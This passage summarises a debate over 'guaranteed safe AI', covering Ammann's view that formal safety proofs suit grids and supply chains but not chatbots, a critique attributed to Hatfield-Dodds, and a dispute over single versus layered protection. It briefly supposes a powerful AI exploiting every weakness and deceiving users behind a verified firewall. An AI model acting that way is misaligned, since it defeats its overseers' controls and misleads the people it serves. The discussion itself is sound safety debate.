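In her reply to the critics, Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language, and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks it suits scientifically well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. Hatfield-Dodds appears to have written a comment complaining that supporters discuss closed, well-understood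 fields when arguing that the approach is feasible, but AI in general when arguing that it is important.

People also disagree about whether one layer of protection is enough partly because they have different aims. Omohundro believes that a powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness, so he considers any complex system without a proof very likely to be unsafe. People who favour several layers want to make attacks take more time and resources, and they can count a verified firewall as progress even if the AI behind it might still deceive its users.
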